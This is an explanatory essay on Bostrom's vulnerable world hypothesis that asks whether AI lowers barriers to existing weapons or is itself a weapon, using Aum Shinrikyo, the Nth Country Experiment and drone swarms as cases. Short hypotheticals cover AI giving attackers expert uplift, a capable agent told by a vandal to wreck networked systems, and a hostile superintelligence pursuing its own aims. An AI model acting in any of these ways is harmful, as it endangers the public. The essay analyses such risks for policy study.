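# AI and easy mass destruction: does AI lower the barriers to other weapons, or is it the weapon?

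## Black balls and easily caused mass destruction

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and introduced most of the vocabulary around it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). One version of the worry concerns inventions that would let a single person or a small group kill on a scale that only states can manage today. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant in two ways that are easy to confuse: it may help people make and use weapons that already exist, or it may itself be the weapon.

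### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent. No one can return a ball to the urn. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and ideologies.

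Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is known ever to have had one. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a metal object had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on physics teaching would set every expelled student guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method on their own. In the optimistic version, governments lose many cities, then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until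 nobody can assemble a bomb. The story changes only a fact about physics and assumes that people are no worse than they are now.

The hypothesis applies to a world in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. A society that left this condition, say through much more effective preventive policing, could survive a black ball, so the hypothesis does not predict that civilization will be destroyed. Bostrom leaves open whether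 the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. With eight billion people alive, the first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is also far beyond past experience. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by perhaps 15 percent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what could justify drastic surveillance or a much stronger world order, and a disaster well short of extinction might.

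He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Easy nuclear weapons illustrate Type 1, the main concern here, and the remaining types work as follows.

- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, so that people who mean no harm devastate civilization by accident when they first use it.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so, for instance because striking first looks safe (a race to build superintelligent AI before it is safe could be a related case).
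- Type 2b: a great many people each gain from some slightly harmful act, and the acts together add up to devastation, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

### Ease against destructiveness

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual would "make civilizational devastation extremely likely". A technology that does more harm per incident can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates the trade-off with three imaginary cases.

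In the "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One bomb would not end civilization, and one plotter would struggle to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities. But the scenario clearly qualifies as a black ball, because hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy the city they live in.

In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous (he mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda in 2001), but most cities would probably survive. He thinks this "might not quite" amount to a civilizational vulnerability.

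"Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five people a year of work, but they make a biological agent instead of a bomb, and releasing it at a single point kills billions. One success anywhere is enough, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. The same effort by the same sort of people is a Type-1 vulnerability here but not in the bomb scenario, purely because a single success does far more damage.

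### Counting attacks

The reasoning behind these verdicts fits in one line. Over a given period,

expected successful attacks = people able × fraction willing × chance of success.

The more destructive each attack is, the fewer successes it takes to cause devastation. As an invented example, suppose that five billion people can make the kitchen-sink bomb, one in a million wants to use it, and half of those who try succeed. They would ruin 2,500 cities. If the attackers act independently, chance moves this total by only about fifty either way, which is why Bostrom says that the conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers. Now suppose the task needs a team of five, the world could supply 20 million such teams, and again one in a million is willing and half succeed. (One in a million is generous, because all five members have to be willing and have to find one another.) The expected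 number of successes is then ten. Ten small nuclear bombs would be an unprecedented horror, but they would not kill 1.2 billion people. If the weapon is instead an agent that kills billions, one release is enough, and even an expected count of three means a 95 percent chance of at least one.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this kind of reasoning into a model of how long a civilization lasts. He counts the entities *E* that control some means of ending civilization and gives each of them the same chance *P* of triggering it in any year. If they act independently and the weapon never fails, the chance of surviving *y* years is

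$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey},$$

and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For example, 3,000 able people who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting leave civilization a median of 231 years, according to Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. With 30,000 such people it is 23 years. *E* includes only those who can do the whole job, from obtaining the weapon to delivering it in sufficient quantity. For nuclear weapons he therefore sets it at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. Knowledge of a design and ability to carry out an attack are very different quantities, and the "people able" term refers to the ability.

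Sotos includes folly, ineptitude and bad safety design in *P*, as well as malice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives an example in which 500 people in a world of ten billion own a "doomsday button", and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of collapse within the decade is 99 percent.

The inputs in these examples are guesses, and the assumption of independence is doubtful in several places. First, ability and willingness tend not to go together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that most people do not want to hurt others. Groups that do will therefore tend to be small, and small groups usually get new capabilities later than corporations and states do. They also struggle to recruit skilled people. If that is right, people who are able to carry out an attack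 are less likely to be willing than people in general, and multiplying population averages overestimates the number of attacks.

The fraction of people willing to cause harm also depends on the act. Bostrom cites the many people who hack computer systems out of curiosity, for money or for a cause as evidence that such motives are common, while granting that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. However, he expects the first nuclear attack by an individual to give others the idea, which would raise the fraction. It would also lead to the confiscations and raids of the Szilard story. A vulnerability that takes hundreds of attacks to do its damage gives governments warning and time to react between attacks, whereas bio-doom may give no warning.

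The record of terrorism also supports low estimates. According to *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, most terrorists are incompetent, impulsive and badly prepared, and the most common number of casualties in an attack is close to zero, although easy ways of doing much greater harm have long existed. The essay concludes that terrorists mostly want something other than casualties. This record is good evidence against counting everyone who joins a violent group in the apocalyptic residual, and it suggests that a lack of means is often not what holds attackers back. It does much less to rule out bio-doom, because a few capable people who intend mass destruction would be enough to cause it, and thousands of failures and small attacks are compatible with such people existing.

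Bostrom also estimates how much a change in one of these terms would matter. If some intervention halved the apocalyptic residual, he says, the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities would fall by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. If a technology lets an average person kill a million people, he considers it about equally likely to allow ten million deaths, a hundred million, a billion or everyone's. The residual needed for devastation is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and halving the residual covers only about 0.3 of one. (His 5 to 10 percent follows if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude.) Only the product of the terms matters, so the same holds for ability. Doubling the number of people who can use a weapon of unknown power changes the risk very little, while multiplying it by a hundred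 covers between a third and two thirds of the range.

### Where AI enters the formula

A civilization lives with many dangerous technologies at once, so the full calculation is a sum over a list:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i N_i \, w_i \, s_i \, h_i$$

For each technology *i* on the list, *N* is the number of people able to use it, *w* the fraction of them who are willing, *s* their chance of success and *h* the harm that one success does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly separates growth in humanity's destructive power from growth in the chance that someone uses it. The power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, mostly because of nuclear weapons. Civilization survived this enormous rise in *h* while *N* stayed tiny.

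People disagree about where AI belongs in this calculation. Sotos separates an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts on the world, such as weapons, laboratories or words. Without such systems, even a very clever intelligence harms nobody. He concludes that the pressing danger from software is specialized programs that let more people use destructive systems, which would raise *N*. A hostile superintelligence would only add one more entity to the 3,000 able to end civilization, shortening the median survival time of 231 years by 28 days. That assumes the machine has the same one-in-a-million chance per year as each of the others. He also considers a machine with a 5 percent chance per year, which he equates to 50,000 ordinary entities. Adding it to the 3,000 people would cut the median to about 13 years. In both cases he counts the machine as an attacker with its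 own aims rather than as a tool that people use.

The risk from AI that people use can be read in two ways. On the threshold-lowering reading, AI matters because it reduces the skill, money and time people need to use many other destructive technologies. This raises *N* and *s* for technologies already on the list. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks the skill, and whom AI would raise to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. In extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he adds that unskilled attackers might gain the most. If so, *w* would also rise without anyone's motives changing, because the people who became able would include many who were already willing.

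On the weapon reading, AI is itself a means of mass destruction that many actors could use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) came close to this view early on when it claimed that AI would soon have destructive potential similar to that of nuclear weapons. This reading adds AI to the list of weapons, with its own *N*, *w*, *s* and *h*, so the total rises even if nothing changes for any other weapon.

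## AI that lowers the barriers to existing weapons

According to the threshold-lowering reading, for at least one existing destructive technology, access to AI substantially raises the number of people able to use it (*N*) or their chance of success (*s*). The baseline is what the same people could do with search engines, textbooks and hired help. "Uplift" is the usual word for the gain in one person's chance of completing the task.

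AI lowers the barriers to an existing weapon only to the extent that it adds to the help already available. A chatbot that repeats a passage from a library book gives almost no uplift, however alarming the passage, because people could already read the book. The danger also depends partly on facts about the existing weapon, such as how much plutonium it needs, which a better chatbot does not change.

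### Technologies that make other technologies easier

A meta-technology is a technology that mainly affects how easily people develop or use other technologies. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) discusses a closely related idea from economics, the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase the economist Griliches used in 1957 about hybrid corn. Breeders could use hybridization to make new varieties of corn for many different localities, not just a single better one. Similarly, optical lenses were useful in spectacles, but they also opened up whole fields of research when used in microscopes and telescopes.

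The term "general-purpose technology" is about breadth. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set three conditions: many sectors use the technology, it has inherent room for improvement, and progress in it makes research in those sectors more productive. Their historical candidates are the steam engine and the electric motor. The third condition makes every general-purpose technology a little like a meta-technology, but its main effect can lie elsewhere. Electricity, for example, powers laboratories but doesn't give anyone a virologist's skills.

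Enabling technologies are narrower than general-purpose technologies (GPTs). Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, calls them "junior GPTs". They keep improving and help people invent other things, but they need not have a measurable effect on the whole economy. He thinks there are hundreds, if not thousands. The DNA synthesis machine, which makes strands of DNA to match a sequence in a computer file, fits this description. It makes many biology projects easier but doesn't help a hacker or a bomb-maker. Cockburn and colleagues give the similar example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered mouse that changed biomedical research but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace.

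AI has moved up this scale. In 2018 Teece still listed it as an enabling technology that might eventually become a general-purpose one. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is now both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that some economists combine the two ideas and model AI as a "general purpose meta-technology".

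For weapons, the "meta" part matters more than the "general purpose" part. Baily and colleagues cite a survey in which about 17 percent of US firms used AI in March 2026. That helps to show whether AI is a general-purpose technology, but it is no evidence that anyone has come closer to making a nerve agent. Breadth still matters, because a capable general model could change *N* and *s* for several weapons at once, and no single industry could then screen for all of them. A better DNA synthesizer changes them only for biological weapons, and the companies that sell synthetic DNA can respond by screening orders for known pathogens. A general model could also help with one weapon and be useless for another, so uplift has to be estimated separately for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that broad training does not make a model competent at everything, and that what it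 can do depends on the tools, permissions and infrastructure that people connect to it.

### The stages of a destructive project

Someone who wants to use a weapon of mass destruction has to get through roughly six stages. Expertise helps with all of them, but much more with some than with others.

| Stage | What cheap expertise can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | Comparing options, dropping hopeless ones | The attackers' willingness to listen |
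| Learning | Finding, explaining and combining published knowledge | Skills that come only with practice |
| Acquiring materials | Knowing what the project needs | The materials, the money and a willing supplier |
| Making | Planning, diagnosing some failures | Equipment, time and practiced hands |
| Delivering | Planning and calculation | Physical access, equipment and realistic tests |
| Avoiding detection | Some planning, less need to recruit specialists | Purchases, premises, neighbors and defectors |

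Tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task and working beside others who can do it, is the hardest item in the table to classify. It is a kind of expertise, so in principle a good teacher could pass it on. But written instructions convey it badly, and it is unclear how much better an AI system does when it can answer questions and look at photographs of failed attempts.

A useful test of whether AI can take over a task is how much time and money it takes to check the result. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares a team of half a dozen mathematicians with a system of AI agents, both trying to break a code. The mathematicians produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. The agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred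 dollars. Nearly all of those ideas may be bad, but the search is still worth running because a computer can reject a bad idea at almost no cost. Laboratory procedures are usually harder to check, because each check uses materials, takes days of work and has to be carried out by someone competent.

Cyberattacks are the extreme case. Almost every stage takes place on a computer, so an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do the work itself instead of advising a person. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how falling AI prices could spread weapons, describes cyber capabilities as almost solely a matter of expertise. It puts nuclear weapons at the other end, because even with free expert advice, a group would still have to pay for uranium enrichment and large-scale industrial manufacturing. It places biological weapons much closer to the cyber end,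 because some non-state groups could afford a laboratory and a starting organism.

Knowledge can help people get around limits on materials. Controls on chemical weapons work largely by tracking particular substances, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI with a strong grasp of chemistry could weaken these controls by finding alternatives. Generous and colleagues go further and say that AI is lowering the requirements for talent, material resources and time. Still, someone would have to buy the substitute materials.

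### Multiplying the stages

A project succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages are independent, the chance of success for the whole project is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$s = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Suppose a would-be attacker has already chosen an approach and has five steps left. The following numbers are invented. If each step has a 0.3 chance of success, the whole project succeeds 0.24 percent of the time. If AI raises that chance to 0.8 for three of the steps and leaves the other two unchanged, the project succeeds 4.6 percent of the time, a 19-fold increase.

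If one of the two unassisted steps depends on a material that hardly anyone can get, its chance of success might be 0.01 instead of 0.3. The same help on the other three steps still raises the overall chance of success 19-fold, but only to 0.15 percent. Even perfect help on those three steps could not raise it above 0.3 percent.

If the apocalyptic residual is one in a million among eight billion people, it contains 8,000 people. The table gives the chance of success per attempt and, in brackets, the expected number of successes if each of them makes one attempt.

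| | No AI help | Three steps at 0.8 | Three steps at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other steps at 0.3 | 0.24% (19) | 4.6% (369) | 9% (720) |
| One other step at 0.01 | 0.008% (0.65) | 0.15% (12) | 0.3% (24) |

If AI makes success 19 times more likely, that could mean 12 attacks or 369, depending on whether there is a bottleneck. With the bottleneck, perfect help on three steps yields 24 successes, hardly more than the 19 that attackers achieve with neither AI nor a bottleneck.

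But a low number of successes is reassuring only for weapons like Bostrom's homemade bombs, which take hundreds of successes to devastate civilization. For his "bio-doom" agent, going from 0.65 to 12 expected successes raises the chance of at least one release from about 48 percent to near certainty, so the 19-fold increase is catastrophic with or without the bottleneck.

The model also implies that help with the hardest step matters most. A step that already succeeds 30 percent of the time can improve by a factor of 3.3 at most, whereas a step that succeeds 1 percent of the time can improve by a factor of 100. AI that solved the hardest step would therefore raise the overall chance of success more than AI that perfected all three of the easier ones.

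The model's assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful, because people who are skilled at one step are more likely to be skilled at the others. In the extreme case, the same 30 percent of attackers succeed at every step and everyone else fails at every step. The project then succeeds 30 percent of the time without AI, and raising the success rate at three steps to 80 percent adds nothing, because the people who gain from the help still fail at the other two. Real attackers fall between this case and the independent one, so the 19-fold figure is probably too high for help of this size.

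The model also includes only one attempt per step. A step with a 0.3 chance of success has a 0.66 chance over three tries, if the attackers can tell when they have failed and nobody catches them first. Repeated attempts help attackers who lack skill much more than those who lack plutonium.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret American project in the 1960s tested the learning stage for nuclear weapons almost in isolation. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government records, has collected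 the available material on the project.

To keep the test clean, the laboratory required the physicists to avoid classified information and to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give them a hint. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They chose a plutonium design, although they could have finished a simpler uranium one much sooner, partly because they found the plutonium problem more interesting. After three person-years of work, they had a final design detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

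Nobody built the weapon. According to an appendix to the project's report, a plant that could produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus roughly $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the pay of several hundred people. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the greatest barrier to nuclear proliferation.

In the model's terms, a small team of good physicists already had a high chance of passing the learning stage in 1967, but a group without state backing had almost no chance of making the material. An AI system that designed bombs flawlessly would therefore raise the product very little. It might let ordinary engineers do what Dobson and Selden did, but they would still have no plutonium. Bostrom's alternative history of the bomb removes this obstacle, and the experiment suggests he was right to think that ignorance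 of the design would not have protected people for long.

The experiment has limits as evidence. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints would pass on some basic facts, but that real understanding is much harder to transfer. The government has blacked out most of the technical content, including the conclusions about whether the design was practicable, so outsiders largely have to take the laboratory's word that it succeeded. Selden did not think obtaining the material was an absolute barrier. Decades later he said that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Generous and colleagues include bomb-building by small groups with limited resources among the AI-related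 nuclear threats that government and laboratory analysts are studying. That threat would matter a great deal if AI found an easier route to the material, but doing so would take a different ability from explaining known routes.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had the money and some of the people it needed to make unconventional weapons. By 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on such weapons. The head of its biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. These details come from Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with leading cult members that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) used for their report *Aum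 Shinrikyo*.

The biological program failed completely. Several times between 1990 and 1993, the cult sprayed large quantities of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria, mostly in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally breathed it in. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either organism.

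Lack of skill clearly played a part. The program's head was not a microbiologist and had no tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a suitably trained person can make a chemical agent by following the recipe. The cult's record fits this, since its sarin attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

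However, several of the cult's failures had little to do with what its members knew. They avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because they feared that investigators would trace an order back to them. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Before the first attacks, members tested the supposed toxin on mice, which stayed healthy. One member reportedly fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult sprayed the material anyway, and a group that ignores its own test results could also ignore an AI adviser.

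However, a candid adviser might have helped most at the beginning. The cult looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and it bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a bomb. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. Judging what was feasible requires no manual skill, and doing it better would have saved the cult years.

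Bleek describes the failure as "over determined". If the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded in growing it, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves during production or release, and the crude equipment would have made few other people ill.

### Was expertise the binding constraint?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* both use Aum to argue that AI makes catastrophic terrorism much more likely. Their arguments differ in emphasis, but put together they rest on these premises:

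1. Some groups want to kill very large numbers of people and will work hard at it.
2. What stops them is mainly missing expertise, rather than money or materials.
3. AI can supply the missing expertise, more and more cheaply.
4. What is left of the cost is within the reach of non-state groups, at least for biological weapons.
5. A single success could be catastrophic, because pathogens reproduce and defenses are slow to catch up.

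Aum is good evidence that such groups exist, though not that they are common. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolized biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the anthrax letters mailed to American media and Congress in 2001.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim that AI can supply expertise by pointing out that some advanced systems without biological safeguards already outscore experts on many virology benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly cover the learning stage. Only trials in a real laboratory can show whether such a system can get a beginner through the bench work.

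The two works use Aum differently to support the premise about missing expertise. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that the cult stumbled because it understood its weapons poorly, and that with more technical assistance it would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Hendrycks and colleagues present the subway attack as the work of a group with limited expertise, and conclude that AI would let similar groups do far worse with engineered pathogens. Danzig's contrast between a recipe and a hands-on feel is a reason to doubt this step from chemistry to biology, since success with sarin is little evidence of how close the cult was to success with bacteria.

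The weapons Aum tried were also less dangerous than those that could devastate civilization. Neither botulinum toxin nor anthrax spreads from person to person as a pandemic virus does. If expert help had made the sarin attack a thousand times deadlier, it would have killed 13,000 people, and it would take about 92,000 such attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The premise that one success could be catastrophic applies to contagious agents, and Aum's serious biological efforts never included one. The group's failures are therefore only indirect evidence about the weapons that matter most for the vulnerable world hypothesis.

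Economists call a constraint binding if relaxing it alone would change the outcome. Bleek's account counts against the premise by that standard, because removing any one of Aum's obstacles would have left the cult facing the next. Knowing enough about strains, for example, would have given the cult a dangerous organism that it could neither grow reliably nor spread.

But this objection applies less to AI than to a human specialist. Most of the obstacles in Bleek's list depend heavily on knowledge, and a broad AI system could help with all of them together. Suppose attackers face five obstacles and have a 0.1 chance of overcoming each (again, invented numbers), so they succeed once in 100,000 tries. A specialist who raises one of those chances to 0.8 makes success eight times likelier, but the overall chance is still less than one in 10,000. An adviser who raises all five to 0.8 increases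 the overall chance to 33 percent. If the need for hands-on skill keeps one of the five at 0.1, the overall chance falls to 4 percent, which is still about 4,000 times the original chance.

An AI adviser can also spare a group the risk of recruiting a human expert, even if the AI knows no more than the expert would. Aum had thousands of members and ample money, but it ran its bacteria program without a trained bacteriologist. Recruiting one would have meant telling an outsider about a plan for mass murder, and the outsider might have gone to the police. A group with an AI adviser would still have to buy equipment and rent premises, which could also expose it.

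The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one in *AI and Cheap Weapons*. Missing expertise was one of Aum's main constraints, and possibly the largest, but secrecy, poor judgment and a lack of practical skill also held it back. This is enough to conclude that broad AI assistance is dangerous, but not that advice alone would have made Aum's program work.

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that they saw no sign so far that AI enables small groups to seriously threaten the survival of society, but that this may reflect only the current state of the technology. The five-obstacle calculation gives a reason to take this caveat seriously. If there are 8,000 attempts and the chance of overcoming each obstacle is 0.1, the expected number of successes is 0.08. If AI raises that chance to 0.8 for one obstacle after another, the expected number rises to 0.6, then 5, 41, 328 and about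 2,600. After the first improvement, each attempt would be eight times as likely to succeed, yet the world would more likely than not have seen no successful attack.

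## AI that is itself the weapon

A would-be attacker who gets only advice from AI still needs plutonium or a pathogen. The weapon reading is about AI systems that leave the attacker nothing else to build. Such a system meets three conditions:

1. Running the AI system produces the harm, without a person having to carry out its advice.
2. Nobody has to build or buy a separate weapon first.
3. Many actors can use it.

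The condition that many actors be able to use the system comes from Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which requires a technology to be easy to use as well as highly destructive. If only two governments could run a highly destructive AI system, it would resemble today's nuclear arsenals more than the homemade bomb Bostrom imagines.

### Three tests

AI nearly always acts through something else, such as a drone, a phone network or a person, so it is often unclear which of the two is the weapon. Three tests help to decide.

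- Removal: take away the other technology and ask whether the harm remains. If it doesn't, the AI was an aid to that technology.
- Substitution: ask whether enough hired human experts could do the same. If they could, the AI supplies skill and labor that a rich enough attacker could have bought.
- Control: ask whether restricting materials would stop the attack. If it would, there is a physical bottleneck outside the AI. (Computer chips don't count as materials here, because restricting them restricts the AI itself.)

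The removal test takes away only what attackers have to make or acquire. It leaves in place what society already runs, such as power grids and the internet, because cutting off the world's electricity would stop almost any attack.

| Case | Does the harm remain without the other technology? | Could hired experts do the same? | Would restricting materials stop it? | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
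| Chatbot advising on a pathogen | No | Yes | Largely | Threshold-lowering |
| Autonomous drone swarm | No | Only for small swarms | Largely | An existing weapon that AI makes larger |
| Mass persuasion campaign | Yes, if people act on it | Mostly, at far greater cost | No | Weapon in form, but a weak one |
| Powerful agent released by a vandal | Yes | Depends on the agent | No | Weapon |

A chatbot that advises someone on making a pathogen is clearly an aid to making a weapon, rather than the weapon itself. There is no harm without the pathogen, a virologist could give the same advice, and suppliers can refuse to sell the materials.

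In a hypothetical case for the agent, a bored vandal starts a very capable AI system on rented computers and tells it to wreck as many other systems as it can reach. The agent does the damage itself, over existing networks, and there is no material to withhold. The substitution test is harder to apply. If the agent is about as good as a skilled human hacker, a large hired team could do the same damage, and the AI contributes cheap labor. But the vandal could not assemble that team, because few professionals would join a project whose only purpose is destruction. When the tests disagree like this, the removal test should count for most, since it checks the first two conditions directly. None of the tests checks whether many actors can use the system, which depends on price and access.

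Whether such an attack could devastate civilization depends on how much of society runs on vulnerable computers. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes how accidents could make several critical systems fail at once if AI comes to run large parts of society, and how civilization could collapse in the extreme case. An attack could cause the same failures. Weeks without power or banking would kill people and cost a lot of money, but the damage would have to last more than a decade, despite repairs, to reach Bostrom's economic threshold.

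### Drone swarms

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny drones that use facial recognition to find and kill people. Its creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can launch as many as they want. Kallenborn (2020) examined that claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* and largely agreed.

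He defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate and adjust their behavior to one another, unlike a large number of drones that people steer or program individually. His conclusion covers only swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they choose both their movements and their targets. Because "weapon of mass destruction" had no agreed definition (an earlier study found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone), he compared these swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on three features.

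Drone swarms resemble nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the amount of harm they can do, because a user can always add more drones. He also thinks swarms share these weapons' inability to spare civilians, at least in the near term, since software would have to tell a rifle from a rake and then a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle. But swarms kill with ordinary guns and explosives rather than radiation, disease or poison.

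That difference is why swarms fail the removal test. Without explosives, the same technology produces displays like the one at the 2018 Olympics, where a thousand drones formed the Olympic rings. In the substitution test, hired pilots could fly a few dozen drones, but Kallenborn considers one operator per attack drone infeasible for a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. AI therefore removes a limit on the weapon's size. In the formula for expected harm, this raises *h*, the harm from one success, for a weapon that already exists. The threshold-lowering reading includes only *N* and *s*, so it leaves out this effect.

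Swarms can in principle pass any threshold of harm, but this is weak evidence that they could cause devastation, because the harm grows only in proportion to the number of drones. Kallenborn's lower figure for deaths at Nagasaki is 39,000. If every drone killed one person, matching that would take 39,000 drones, and reaching Bostrom's threshold would take 1.2 billion. An apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people would need 150,000 drones each, with no misses. Larger bombs would reduce the number of drones needed, but the attackers would have to obtain those bombs. In a later talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn likened swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. These are much closer to Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" than to his "bio-doom" agent.

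Probably few actors could use a true swarm, in which drones coordinate with one another. Kallenborn knew of no non-state group that had developed one and found no commercial software for coordinating drones. Such groups had still used many drones at a time. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and in January 2018 thirteen drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia claimed to have stopped all thirteen without injuries. Defenders have many more options against drones than against a nuclear or biological attack, including nets and jamming, and one inventory found 537 counter-drone systems on the market.

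Since that study, states have moved closer to the weapon he described. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat in May 2021. Kallenborn still classes swarms as weapons of mass destruction in that chapter, but adds that they need a strong industrial base. Whittlestone and Clarke also think there is a strong case for that label, and cite a United Nations report suggesting that autonomous weapons may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya. They add that swarms would be harder to detect than most weapons of mass destruction, while Kallenborn considers poor stealth one of a swarm's main weaknesses. Both could be right if the drones are easy to detect in flight but not while hidden in trucks.

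By November 2026, there were growing reports that militaries were testing and deploying autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that outsiders often cannot tell how much of a given attack a human controlled. It also reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. Wider access would bring these weapons closer to meeting the condition about many actors, but the warning is a forecast.

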